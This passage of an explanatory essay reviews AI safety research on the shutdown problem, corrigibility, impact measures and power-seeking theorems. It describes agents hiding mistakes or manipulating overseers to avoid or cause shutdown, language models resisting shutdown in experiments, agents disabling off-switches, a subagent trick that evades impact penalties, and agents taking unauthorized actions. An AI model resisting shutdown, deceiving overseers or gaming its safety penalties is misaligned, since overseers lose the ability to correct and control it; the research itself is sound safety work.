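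*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which Armstrong co-authored, analysed a version of this idea. In the paper, a system is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The model has an agent that takes an action a₁, makes an observation o that shows whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then takes a second action a₂. The programmers have written two utility functions. Uₙ is their first attempt to describe their normal goals and may contain mistakes, while Uₛ rewards shutting down.

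The obvious way to combine them is to use Uₙ if nobody presses the button and Uₛ if somebody does. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a press, and working normally is worth 10 if it doesn't happen. The agent can also spend 1 unit hiding its mistakes, which cuts the chance of a press to 10%. If shutting down is worth 1, the two options are worth:

- work normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5
- hide mistakes: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2

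The agent therefore hides its mistakes. If the programmers raise the value of shutting down to 20, working normally is worth 15. But spending 1 unit on alarming the programmers is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9 if it raises the chance of a press to 90%. Soares and colleagues warn that such an agent might deliberately cause harm to get itself switched off.

Armstrong's technique adds a correction term, f:

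U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₙ(a₁, o, a₂) if nobody presses the button,

U(a₁, o, a₂) = Uₛ(a₁, o, a₂) + f(a₁) if somebody does,

where f(a₁) = E[Uₙ | no press; a₁] − E[Uₛ | press; a₁].

E is the average value the agent expects after taking action a₁. The first part of f gives the agent the value it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels the value it expects from shutting down. Suppose normal work is worth 10 without a press and shutting down is worth 1. Then f is 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent expects 10 whether or not anyone presses the button. If it uses up one unit hiding its mistakes or alarming people, it expects only 9 either way, so it works normally.

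### Five requirements and two failures

Soares and colleagues list five requirements for the combined utility function:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It gives no incentive to cause one.
4. It gives the agent an incentive to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes Uₙ.

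The requirements concern incentives because Soares and colleagues didn't want an agent that looks for ways around its restrictions, even if its designers expect it to find none.

The corrected function meets the first requirement. After a press, f is fixed, so the agent can raise its score only by shutting down well. The function fails the second and third requirements, although the example above suggests that it meets them. The paper shows this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so the agent expects 5 if it only watches. Suppose it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Now the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[Uₙ | no press] is 10, and f raises the value of the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which breaks the third requirement. If somebody else has built an arm that presses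 the button on heads, the agent expects 0 and can raise this to 5 by removing the arm, which breaks the second requirement.

The scheme fails the fourth requirement more badly. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines stop after a button press takes 0.01 units of effort. Uₛ is 1 if everything stops safely and −1,000 if the machines keep running.

| Software | Value without a press | Uₛ after a press | Correction f | Total after a press |
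|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 9.99 | 1 | 8.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines keep running | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the machines that keep running, because f compensates it for the penalty. It would do the same however large the penalty was.

Before anyone presses the button, the agent acts exactly like one that maximizes Uₙ and is certain that nobody will. Soares and colleagues accept that this behavior meets the fifth requirement on one reading, but it also causes both failures. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the machinery failure, but its agent acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

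### Publishing the requirements

Soares and colleagues published the requirements as an open problem, with the coin and the machinery as test cases, rather than defending utility indifference as a scheme with some known limitations. MIRI announced corrigibility as "a new problem area". Soares and colleagues also acknowledge what they assume away, mainly the difficulty of defining a safe shutdown. For example, an agent putting up a building could endanger people nearby if it stopped its cranes immediately, but taking the building down might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

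Soares and colleagues thought the coin failure might be fixable if the agent stopped treating its own plan to press the button as evidence about the coin. The machinery failure looked harder because the fourth and fifth requirements are in tension. An agent that puts preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. They could not say how much effort would be right, and they acknowledged that this left part of their success condition vague.

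Arbital's *Utility indifference* states the problem more generally. A switch changes an AI system from one utility function to another, and the system should want to keep the switch working without wanting to cause or prevent its use. Despite the title, a solution could meet these conditions without using Armstrong's compensation.

A numbered list of requirements makes later work easier to judge. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) reports that its method for modifying an agent's goal meets the first, second, third and fifth requirements, and that an extension meets the fourth, so a sceptical reader can start by checking the extension. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) deliberately violate the third requirement by giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that it does useful work as a means to that end. This exposes their proposal to the 2015 paper's objection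 that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, which they argue they can answer.

### A theorem that shows what to give up

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley restated the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses the button, don't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue goals competently. His version has no utility functions Uₙ and Uₛ to combine, and it leaves out the requirement about building other agents.

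Thorstad (2026) sets out the first of Thornley's theorems in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely. The theorem assumes six conditions, including that the agent's preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z) and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

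The agent will leave the shutdown button alone only if it has no preference about whether the button is pressed. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, explains why such indifference is rare. Suppose an agent that makes paperclips values a short run and a long run equally. If the long run then yields one more paperclip, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. Armstrong's correction term restores indifference whenever something upsets it.

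But results like this assume that the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that any lack of preference disappears once one of the options gets slightly better. Human preferences are often incomplete. Someone might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though they prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Thornley proposes giving up completeness. His theorem ruled out many solutions, but it also listed conditions that a new solution could violate.

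He wants agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length (POST), where a trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters before shutdown. The paperclip agent would prefer ten paperclips in a day to five in a day, but would have no preference between five in a day and a million in a year, by which he means it would choose between them at random.

Real agents usually can't choose when they will be shut down and can only change the odds. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, a POST agent choosing between uncertain options with the same possible lengths picks the option X with the largest value of

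Σ uₗ(X),

where uₗ(X) is the expected utility of X if the trajectory has length l. An ordinary agent would multiply each term by the probability of that length, but this agent leaves the probabilities out. Suppose it can earn $1 now, or earn nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The first option is worth $1 whether or not shutdown comes early, so its sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The second has a sum of 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses to wait for the $3.

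Since the probability of shutdown isn't in the sum, the agent gains nothing by changing that probability. Resisting shutdown also usually uses time and computing power that the agent could have spent on its goal. Thornley concludes that POST agents would almost never resist shutdown, even if their goals were bad.

The same feature can make these agents worse at their work. The agent in the example would wait for the $3 even if it had a 99% chance of being shut down first, although waiting would then earn 3 cents on average instead of $1. Developers can train an agent to give some lengths more weight than others, but it won't change those weights when it learns that shutdown has become more likely.

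Thornley discusses several exceptions. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site, so he recommends having more than one way to shut it down. An agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. He replies that exact copies would share the original's lack of preference, and that making a different kind of agent would probably require training that people could notice. This doesn't fully answer the 2015 paper's machinery example, because the software that controls a crane might be neither a copy of the agent nor a product of training.

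### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, first tested the idea on simple agents that collect coins in a small grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to neural networks and to grids that the agents had not seen in training. Each grid contains a button that delays shutdown, which gives the agent more time to collect coins. The agent plays the same grid many times in training, and a coin worth c earns it the reward

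λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, a is the number of earlier runs of the length the agent has chosen this time, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9, runs can be long or short, and the agent's first two runs were long. In the third run, (i − 1)/k is 1. Another long run multiplies the reward by 0.9^(2 − 1) = 0.9, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9^(0 − 1) ≈ 1.11. The agent can't alternate because it can't remember its earlier runs. Its best policy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

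On the new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 for randomness between lengths, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0. Even odds between two lengths would score 1. The more random agents also collected about 74% of the coin value available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents trained with two standard algorithms. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this advantage and suggest that the randomness reduced overfitting.

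They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids. In one test, the model could earn a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer, which reduced oversight. The ordinary model did this 91% of the time and the specially trained model 47%. This is an improvement, but it is close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. The option that kept oversight gave a higher reward for any given length, so an agent that behaved as Thornley's theory predicts should have chosen it every time.

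A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has better evidence, from tests in which language models could give something up to influence when shutdown occurs. Training reduced the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. For both models, the share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1% or less. But even a 23% chance of influencing its shutdown would be far too high for a dangerous system.

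### Disputes over the statement

Thorstad objects that this training makes agents less capable. Given a choice between a coin worth 2 in a short run and one worth 4 in a long run, an ordinary agent would always collect the 4, while one that chose each length half the time would average 3. If the coin in the long run were worth 100, the second agent would average only 51, yet it would still get the maximum usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues score each run against the best run of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from usefulness in the everyday sense, but they use it because an agent that always chose the longer run would have the kind of preference that leads to resisting shutdown. Part of the loss in capability therefore comes from the problem's requirement that agents not resist shutdown.

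Thorstad also thinks the theorem leaves out what happens when somebody asks an agent to shut down. His dog prefers to eat disgusting things off the ground but drops them when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, so an agent that cares about what people want may comply.

Soares and colleagues' 2015 paper contains a possible reply. It describes an agent whose goal is people's internal satisfaction, but which is uncertain what produces it. The agent would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people. Thorstad's argument works only if the agent gives weight to the shutdown request itself. He accepts that advanced agents might not, but says that anyone who believes they won't must argue for it.

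He proposes limiting the problem to cases where an agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. In those cases, the agent should shut down on request and not try to prevent the request. He drops the ban on causing shutdown, since an agent about to cause a catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. This version is closer to the reason many people care about shutdown, but it would be much harder to test because nobody can stage such a catastrophe.

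Existing experiments involve far lower stakes. Thorstad describes one in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated it in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. This suggests that much of the resistance came from confusion about the instructions, but it is little evidence about agents that have a strong reason to resist.

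*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) changes the setting instead. Its agent tries to satisfy the preferences in a person's message, which includes a shutdown instruction that the agent could block or cause. The paper requires, among other conditions, that preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown not depend on each other.

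### Problem lists by research area

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes many problems through its Alignment Project. *Learning Theory*, one of the project's research agendas, covers how training unfolds, how models generalise, scalable oversight, and robustness to the worst case. For each area, it summarises the problem, explains why it matters, lists established subproblems with references, and lists questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

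Some of the questions come from gaps in older proposals. For example, the guarantees for some forms of debate cover all but a small fraction of cases, so AISI asks how developers could keep that fraction equally small after deployment, or limit what a system can do in the remaining cases. Starting from Christiano's restriction to low stakes, AISI also asks whether developers could apply something like retraining to an agent's candidate actions before it carries any of them out.

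The format makes it easy for specialists to find a question in their own field, but most entries are less complete than the shutdown problem. For instance, AISI asks what role random noise plays in training, which someone could study for years without a clear way to tell when they had finished. Few entries include counterexamples that a solution must handle. A researcher who takes up one of these questions will usually have to define the success condition first.

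### How recasting goes wrong

A problem statement can keep the assumption that made the original scheme fail. The 2015 requirements describe what a utility function U must do, so a solver who took them literally would have looked only for better utility functions and missed incomplete preferences. Soares and colleagues did mention that a solution might require abandoning utility maximization entirely. Thornley's version allows such a solution because it describes what the agent does.

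A problem statement may also allow a solution that is correct but useless. An agent that sits idle until someone presses the button, and then shuts down, meets the first four of the 2015 requirements, and only the fifth rules it out. One of AISI's new questions is whether anyone can prove an upper limit on how quickly models forget safety constraints during further training. A limit that allows immediate, total forgetting would hold for any model, so the statement should say how tight the limit has to be. AISI avoids this difficulty when it asks for an oversight method that declines unsafe questions, because it also asks for a guarantee that the downside of declining won't be too large. Before publishing a problem, its author can look for a trivial answer that meets every condition.

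Finally, a good solution to a subproblem may not fit into any overall plan. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski lists recognised subproblems, such as reward hacking and inner alignment, and points out that no specific plan combines them, so someone who solves one in isolation can't be confident that the solution will be useful. He recommends playing the builder-breaker game on the whole of alignment for a while before choosing a subproblem. Stating the subproblems carefully enough would avoid this difficulty, but he thinks researchers are still too confused about the key concepts to do that, so he prefers informal statements that can be formalised in several ways.

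One commenter went further and said that nobody had yet divided alignment into even two parts that people could work on separately. The shutdown problem comes fairly close to being such a part, since Thornley says where he expects a solution to fit. Developers would first try to build agents that do what people want, then train them not to resist shutdown, and rely on POST if both efforts failed. But his version leaves out the requirement about building other agents, so a solution to it would suit a plan in which people watch what their agents build. A plan that lets agents build whatever they like would also need a solution to the machinery example.

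## Impact measures: from a penalty on side effects to a theory of power

The hope behind impact measures was that an AI system with the wrong goal would do little harm if it barely changed the world. A powerful system with the goal of filtering spam might shut down the internet, because that does stop the spam. Rather than forbid such plans one by one, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed subtracting a single penalty:

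U = u − μR.

Here u is the system's success at filtering spam, R measures its whole effect on the world, and μ sets how much that effect counts. Only u has an upper limit, so no amount of success could make up for an enormous impact.

To measure R, Armstrong and Levinstein compared the world where the system turns on with one where its start signal fails. These worlds always differ in detail, since every action moves some atoms. They therefore suggested describing the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R would be the largest change in the probability of any combination of these facts. They called this "twenty billion questions", and hoped that no system could take over the world without changing some of the answers. Because R measures changes in probability, it leaves out effects the system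 couldn't have foreseen. If the system serves an unpredictable voter apricots for breakfast and this happens to swing a close election, its impact still counts as low.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) gave a reason to penalize change in general. Our surroundings already suit us fairly well, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. The paper also suggested penalizing influence, so that a system would avoid positions from which it could easily cause side effects. The idea that survived was closer to this suggestion than to measuring changes in variables such as the air pressure in Dhaka.

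People do want AI systems to have some impact. A designer could start with a large μ, which makes the system do nothing, and lower it until the system does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein warned that a million small reductions might have no effect and the next one might lead straight to dangerous behaviour. They also considered splitting a task between two systems. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and each system works out one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Each is designed to optimise only for worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. But both systems are actually on, so the laser hits. The arrangement fails if either system can notice that the other is running.

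### Baseline, deviation and weight

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, made the proposal much easier to test by splitting the penalty into parts. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state).

The baseline is the state of the world we compare against, the deviation measure d is how we measure the difference from it, and β is the weight on the penalty. A designer can change one and keep the others, and so can find out which choice was responsible when an agent misbehaves.

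An obvious baseline is the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. The agent's task is only to walk to a particular square. But nobody can restore the starting state once the customer eats the sushi, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the sushi off the belt on the way. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*.

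The *inaction* baseline avoids interference by comparing the current state of the world with the state it would be in if the agent had never done anything. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen. But suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase breaks in the baseline world, so every step with an intact vase adds to the penalty. The agent's best plan is therefore to rescue the vase, collect the reward and put the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

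The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. The agent is then penalized only once for rescuing the vase, at the time of the rescue, and gains nothing by undoing it later. But this baseline needs a correction for delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent is never penalized for breaking it. The designer therefore has to simulate what would happen if the agent took each action and then did nothing more.

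The deviation measure causes a different problem. Suppose we measure only how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible action then incurs the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase may as well break a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues replaced this with *relative reachability*, which averages the loss of access over all N possible states:

d = (1/N) Σ max(B(s) − C(s), 0).

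B(s) is how easily the agent could reach state s from the baseline, and C(s) is how easily it can reach s now. In the simplest version, each is 1 if s is reachable and 0 if it isn't. Suppose there are ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If pushing a box to the right leaves nine of them reachable, the penalty is 0.1. If pushing it into a corner leaves four, the penalty is 0.6, so the agent has a reason to keep the box out of the corner.

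In Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent took the sushi when relative reachability used the starting-state baseline, and it put the vase back on the belt when the discounted version used the inaction baseline. With the stepwise baseline, it did neither. These results show each design at its best, because the researchers chose β separately for every penalty and environment, using a performance score that the agent never saw. A designer who hadn't anticipated a side effect would have no such score.

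### Preserving the ability to do other things

Reachability treats every state as equally important. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) instead measures the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. The paper treats choosing a reward as a process in which designers notice and correct mistakes. An early mistake matters most if it destroys something that the corrected goal will need. An agent that stays able to achieve many different goals will probably stay able to achieve the correct one, even though nobody has written it down yet.

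Attainable utility preservation (AUP) gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total future reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The agent's reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)].

The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals. They serve only to measure how much an action changes what it could do.

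Suppose a robot has to cross a room. The direct route goes through a vase and earns a reward of 1, while the route around it takes longer and earns 0.95. If we treat each route as a single action, the auxiliary values might be:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Go around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the vase to the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Reach the window | 6 | 6 | 5.8 |
| Clean the floor | 4 | 3 | 3.8 |

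The values for doing nothing add up to 20. Going through the vase changes the values by 10 + 0 + 1 = 11, so the scaled penalty is 11/20 = 0.55. Going around changes them by 0.4, so the penalty is 0.02. With λ = 0.67, going through the vase is worth 1 − 0.67 × 0.55 ≈ 0.63 and going around is worth about 0.94, so the robot goes around. It will break the vase if λ is below about 0.09, and it won't cross the room at all if λ is above 47.5.

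The absolute value signs mean that the penalty also applies when the agent becomes *more* able to achieve the auxiliary goals. Suppose that people are about to switch the agent off. An agent that is off can achieve nothing, so disabling the off-switch leaves it much more able to achieve these goals than doing nothing would. If the penalty counted only losses, the agent could disable the switch without being penalized.

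Turner and colleagues tested the formula in five small grid worlds with 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused a particular side effect. They also changed one design choice at a time:

| Agent | Crate in corner | Bumping into person | Off-switch | Vase put back | Blocking a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
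| AUP, starting-state baseline | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction baseline | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, counting only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, learned without simulation | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |

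The version without simulation failed because of a delayed effect. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's reward counts 0.996 times as much as the previous step's. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. But an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent gets the full 250 or is switched off.

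Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too, if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. So the table is better evidence for those two choices than for attainable utility itself. More surprisingly, five random auxiliary goals were enough in the crate environment. If abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, finding one that happened to protect the crate would have taken an enormous number of random goals.

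### SafeLife

These grid worlds had dozens of states and one possible side effect each. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) offered a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many live neighbours they have. It has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance can spread in ways that are hard to predict. SafeLife scores an agent's performance on the task separately from its side effects.

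In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained agents to create grey cells in marked areas or to remove red ones. The levels also contained patterns of green cells, which did not affect the task reward. The side-effect score compared the green cells at the end of an episode with how they would have looked if the agent had left them alone.

Random auxiliary goals would have been too hard to learn in such large environments. The agent instead explored at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, and that number became the reward for a single auxiliary goal. The comparison was with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm, without any penalty:

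| Task | AUP's task reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The results are encouraging but uneven. An agent with a cruder penalty, based on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, caused fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks but also earned less reward. On the last task, where the world changes by itself, it usually wandered about and earned no reward, which is roughly what Krakovna and colleagues' work on baselines would lead us to expect.

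In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. When they used more levels, side effects tended to increase, but AUP still caused fewer than PPO. Adding auxiliary goals, which had helped in the small grids, didn't help here, and they could not explain why. As they increased λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

### The agent that builds a helper

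AUP measures how much the agent's own abilities change, and Stuart Armstrong found a way to exploit this. The agent builds a second agent, or subagent, that pursues the original goal without any penalty. The first agent then does nothing forever. The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so the subagent can transform the world without the first agent incurring any further penalty.

Building a powerful helper should incur a large penalty, since it would greatly increase what the first agent could achieve. Suppose the agent can currently score 10 on some auxiliary goal and an obedient helper would raise this to 1,000, so the penalty would reflect a change of 990. But the agent can design the helper to hold the agent back, so that the agent can still score only 10. The change is then zero, even though the helper itself is unrestricted.

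In an appendix on how a subagent could get powerful, Armstrong explained that the helper has many ways to fix the first agent's expected rewards. One is to commit to doing something whenever the first agent asks. The first agent never asks, but being able to ask is enough to change the calculated penalty. He thought a similar approach would work with the inaction baseline, though less cleanly.

This refutes the claim that an agent whose abilities hardly change must have had little effect on the world. Armstrong thought that a subagent would mostly neutralize AUP's penalty, but not the one from twenty billion questions. The older measure is based on the state of the world, so it would still register the subagent's effect on Dhaka. The problem comes partly from the feature that made AUP pass the off-switch test. AUP penalizes the agent for becoming more powerful, which gives the agent a reason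 to put the power somewhere else.

A designer could try to forbid subagents, but would first have to define them. The rule would presumably allow a spreadsheet and forbid a copy of the agent, but it would also have to classify the many programs in between. The counterexample requires an agent that can build a powerful helper. No agent in SafeLife could do this, so the counterexample does not invalidate the experimental results.

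### Problems with doing nothing

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviewed the whole approach and found difficulties in each of its three parts. The baselines assume that doing nothing is safe. A cleaning robot can stop at any moment, but an agent driving a car on a motorway will crash if it does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had noticed the same problem. If the baseline at every moment is a crash, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

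Offsetting isn't always bad either. An agent that goes out to buy groceries has to open the front door, and we want it to close the door behind it because the wind might otherwise knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. Under the inaction baseline, it has an incentive to close the door, but also to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues concluded that neither baseline was satisfactory. They suggested allowing an agent to undo the means it used for a task, such as opening the door, but not the consequences of completing it. This requires a causal model of the task, and they had no general method for tasks without a clear end.

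Deviation measures have trouble distinguishing harmful changes from harmless ones. Suppose a chemical plant can use one reaction that releases 100 kilograms of oxygen or another that releases 10 kilograms of poison. A penalty on the mass of waste is smaller for the poison. Raising λ never makes oxygen the better choice, and eventually it shuts the plant down. AUP could handle the example if the designer chose auxiliary goals that reflect the harm done by poison, but the designer would then have to specify what people value, which the impact measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

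Lindner and colleagues also repeated Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that a designer who lowers the weight λ in fixed steps might go directly from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. Turner and colleagues had been more hopeful in 2019, because lowering λ seemed to work in their gridworld experiments. In the vase example above, the safe range runs from 0.09 to 47.5, which would be hard to skip over. But I chose the numbers in that example, and nobody knows how wide the range would be for a powerful system.

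The original problem was still open in 2023, when Naiff and Goel reviewed the proposals in *Low-impact agency*. They found a formal definition of low impact "elusive" and suggested directions for more research.

### What later work kept

The division into baseline, deviation and weight has remained useful. Lindner and colleagues organized their review around it, and even people who reject every existing choice for the three parts can use it to say exactly what they reject.

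*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP. It keeps the comparison with a baseline action but allows any scoring function in place of the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals. It also addresses the problem of choosing λ by adjusting it while the system runs, using conformal methods, which set thresholds so that errors stay within a chosen rate. This gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Like Christiano's low-stakes bound, this guarantee is most useful when no single outcome is a disaster.

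Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also descends from AUP, but asks much less of it. Nayebi's agent has five separate utility functions:

1. deferring to people
2. preserving their access to the off-switch
3. telling the truth
4. having a low impact, which it measures with an extension of AUP based on the agent's beliefs
5. doing its task, with a limit on how much reward this can earn

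The functions are weighted so that a gain in one lower on the list never outweighs a loss in one higher up. An agent therefore can't make up for disabling the off-switch, however well it does its task. Nayebi proves that this ordering holds even with some approximation error.

In 2017 the penalty had to make almost any goal safe by itself. In Nayebi's framework it ranks fourth among five functions, and other parts of the design deal with shutdown. Nayebi also requires any subagents to obey shutdown commands, which answers part of Armstrong's counterexample, although a subagent could still do a lot of damage before anyone gave such a command. The framework also assumes that developers can train accurate versions of the five functions. Nayebi acknowledges that the risk of reward hacking then depends on the quality of the training data and evaluation.

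### From impact to power

The most influential surviving idea is that an event has a large impact on someone if it changes their ability to get what they want. In his posts on *impact regularization*, Turner proposed a new impact measure in September 2018, and by October 2019 he was arguing that the state of the world is the wrong thing to measure. He had come to suspect that AUP's random auxiliary goals worked because they all measured roughly the same thing, the agent's power. For example, breaking equipment reduces an agent's ability to achieve most goals, and disabling an off-switch increases it.

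Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this suspicion mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. The work is directly connected to impact measures, and Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), includes the work on AUP.

They define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)].

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The discount factor γ sets how much the next step counts compared with this one, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step.

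Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of one random number, 1/2. If an agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it prefers, its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers, which is 2/3. With 99 states to choose from, it is 0.99.

The theorems then show that optimal behaviour usually keeps such choices open. The argument works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden, and will stay there. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these three states in six ways, and being switched off has the highest reward in only two of them. In the other four, an agent that maximizes its average reward should avoid shutdown. If there were 99 states besides shutdown, it should avoid shutdown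 in 99% of the assignments. This is true whichever rewards we start with, so we don't need to assume that rewards are random.

Breaking the vase also removes options, so for most reward functions an optimal agent has a reason not to break it immediately. An agent that tends to keep its options open may therefore be careful with vases for the same reason it resists being switched off. Impact measures were meant to stop agents from destroying options, but the theorems drew attention to agents that preserve their own options at other people's expense.

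Turner and colleagues acknowledged several limits. Their results cover only agents that behave optimally in a finite world they can observe completely. Sometimes gaining power is a detour that most goals don't justify. Counting reward functions also treats them all as equally likely, whereas designers try to choose good ones. And the theorems don't show that an agent that gains power will take it from people. Turner and colleagues conjectured but did not prove that agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

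### What the theorems don't show

In July 2022 Turner decided that he had made a more basic mistake. He had spent thousands of hours proving theorems about agents that maximize reward before realizing that training a system with rewards doesn't necessarily produce one that tries to get reward. He thinks a reward often works much like a setting for how strongly the system should learn from each example, which leaves open what the system ends up wanting, if anything. He now warns that his 2018 proposal for AUP depends on the same misconception.

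The theorems are still true, but applying them to a trained system requires a further premise connecting the system's behaviour to the behaviour that is optimal for some reward function. An argument from the theorems that real systems are likely to seek power would depend on this premise, and the mathematics doesn't support it. Even without the premise, trained systems may not be safe. A system might acquire goals for which power is useful without caring about reward at all, and the reasons why power is useful would still apply.

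Turner's reassessment matters much less for the SafeLife experiments. They measured what agents did after training with the penalty, so the results don't depend on what the agents were trying to do.

### Unrequested actions by today's agents

SafeLife also tested side effects separately from task success, and researchers now do something similar with language-model agents. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program checked each record of actions twice, once for whether the agent achieved the goal and once for whether it did anything the user hadn't authorized. The agents caused unauthorized side effects in 15.2% of runs, and in 38.8% when the request was ambiguous, as a request to email Sam might be if the user knew two Sams. Among models with similar task success rates, side-effect rates differed by a factor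 of 4.7, so a developer who looked only at task success would miss most of this difference.

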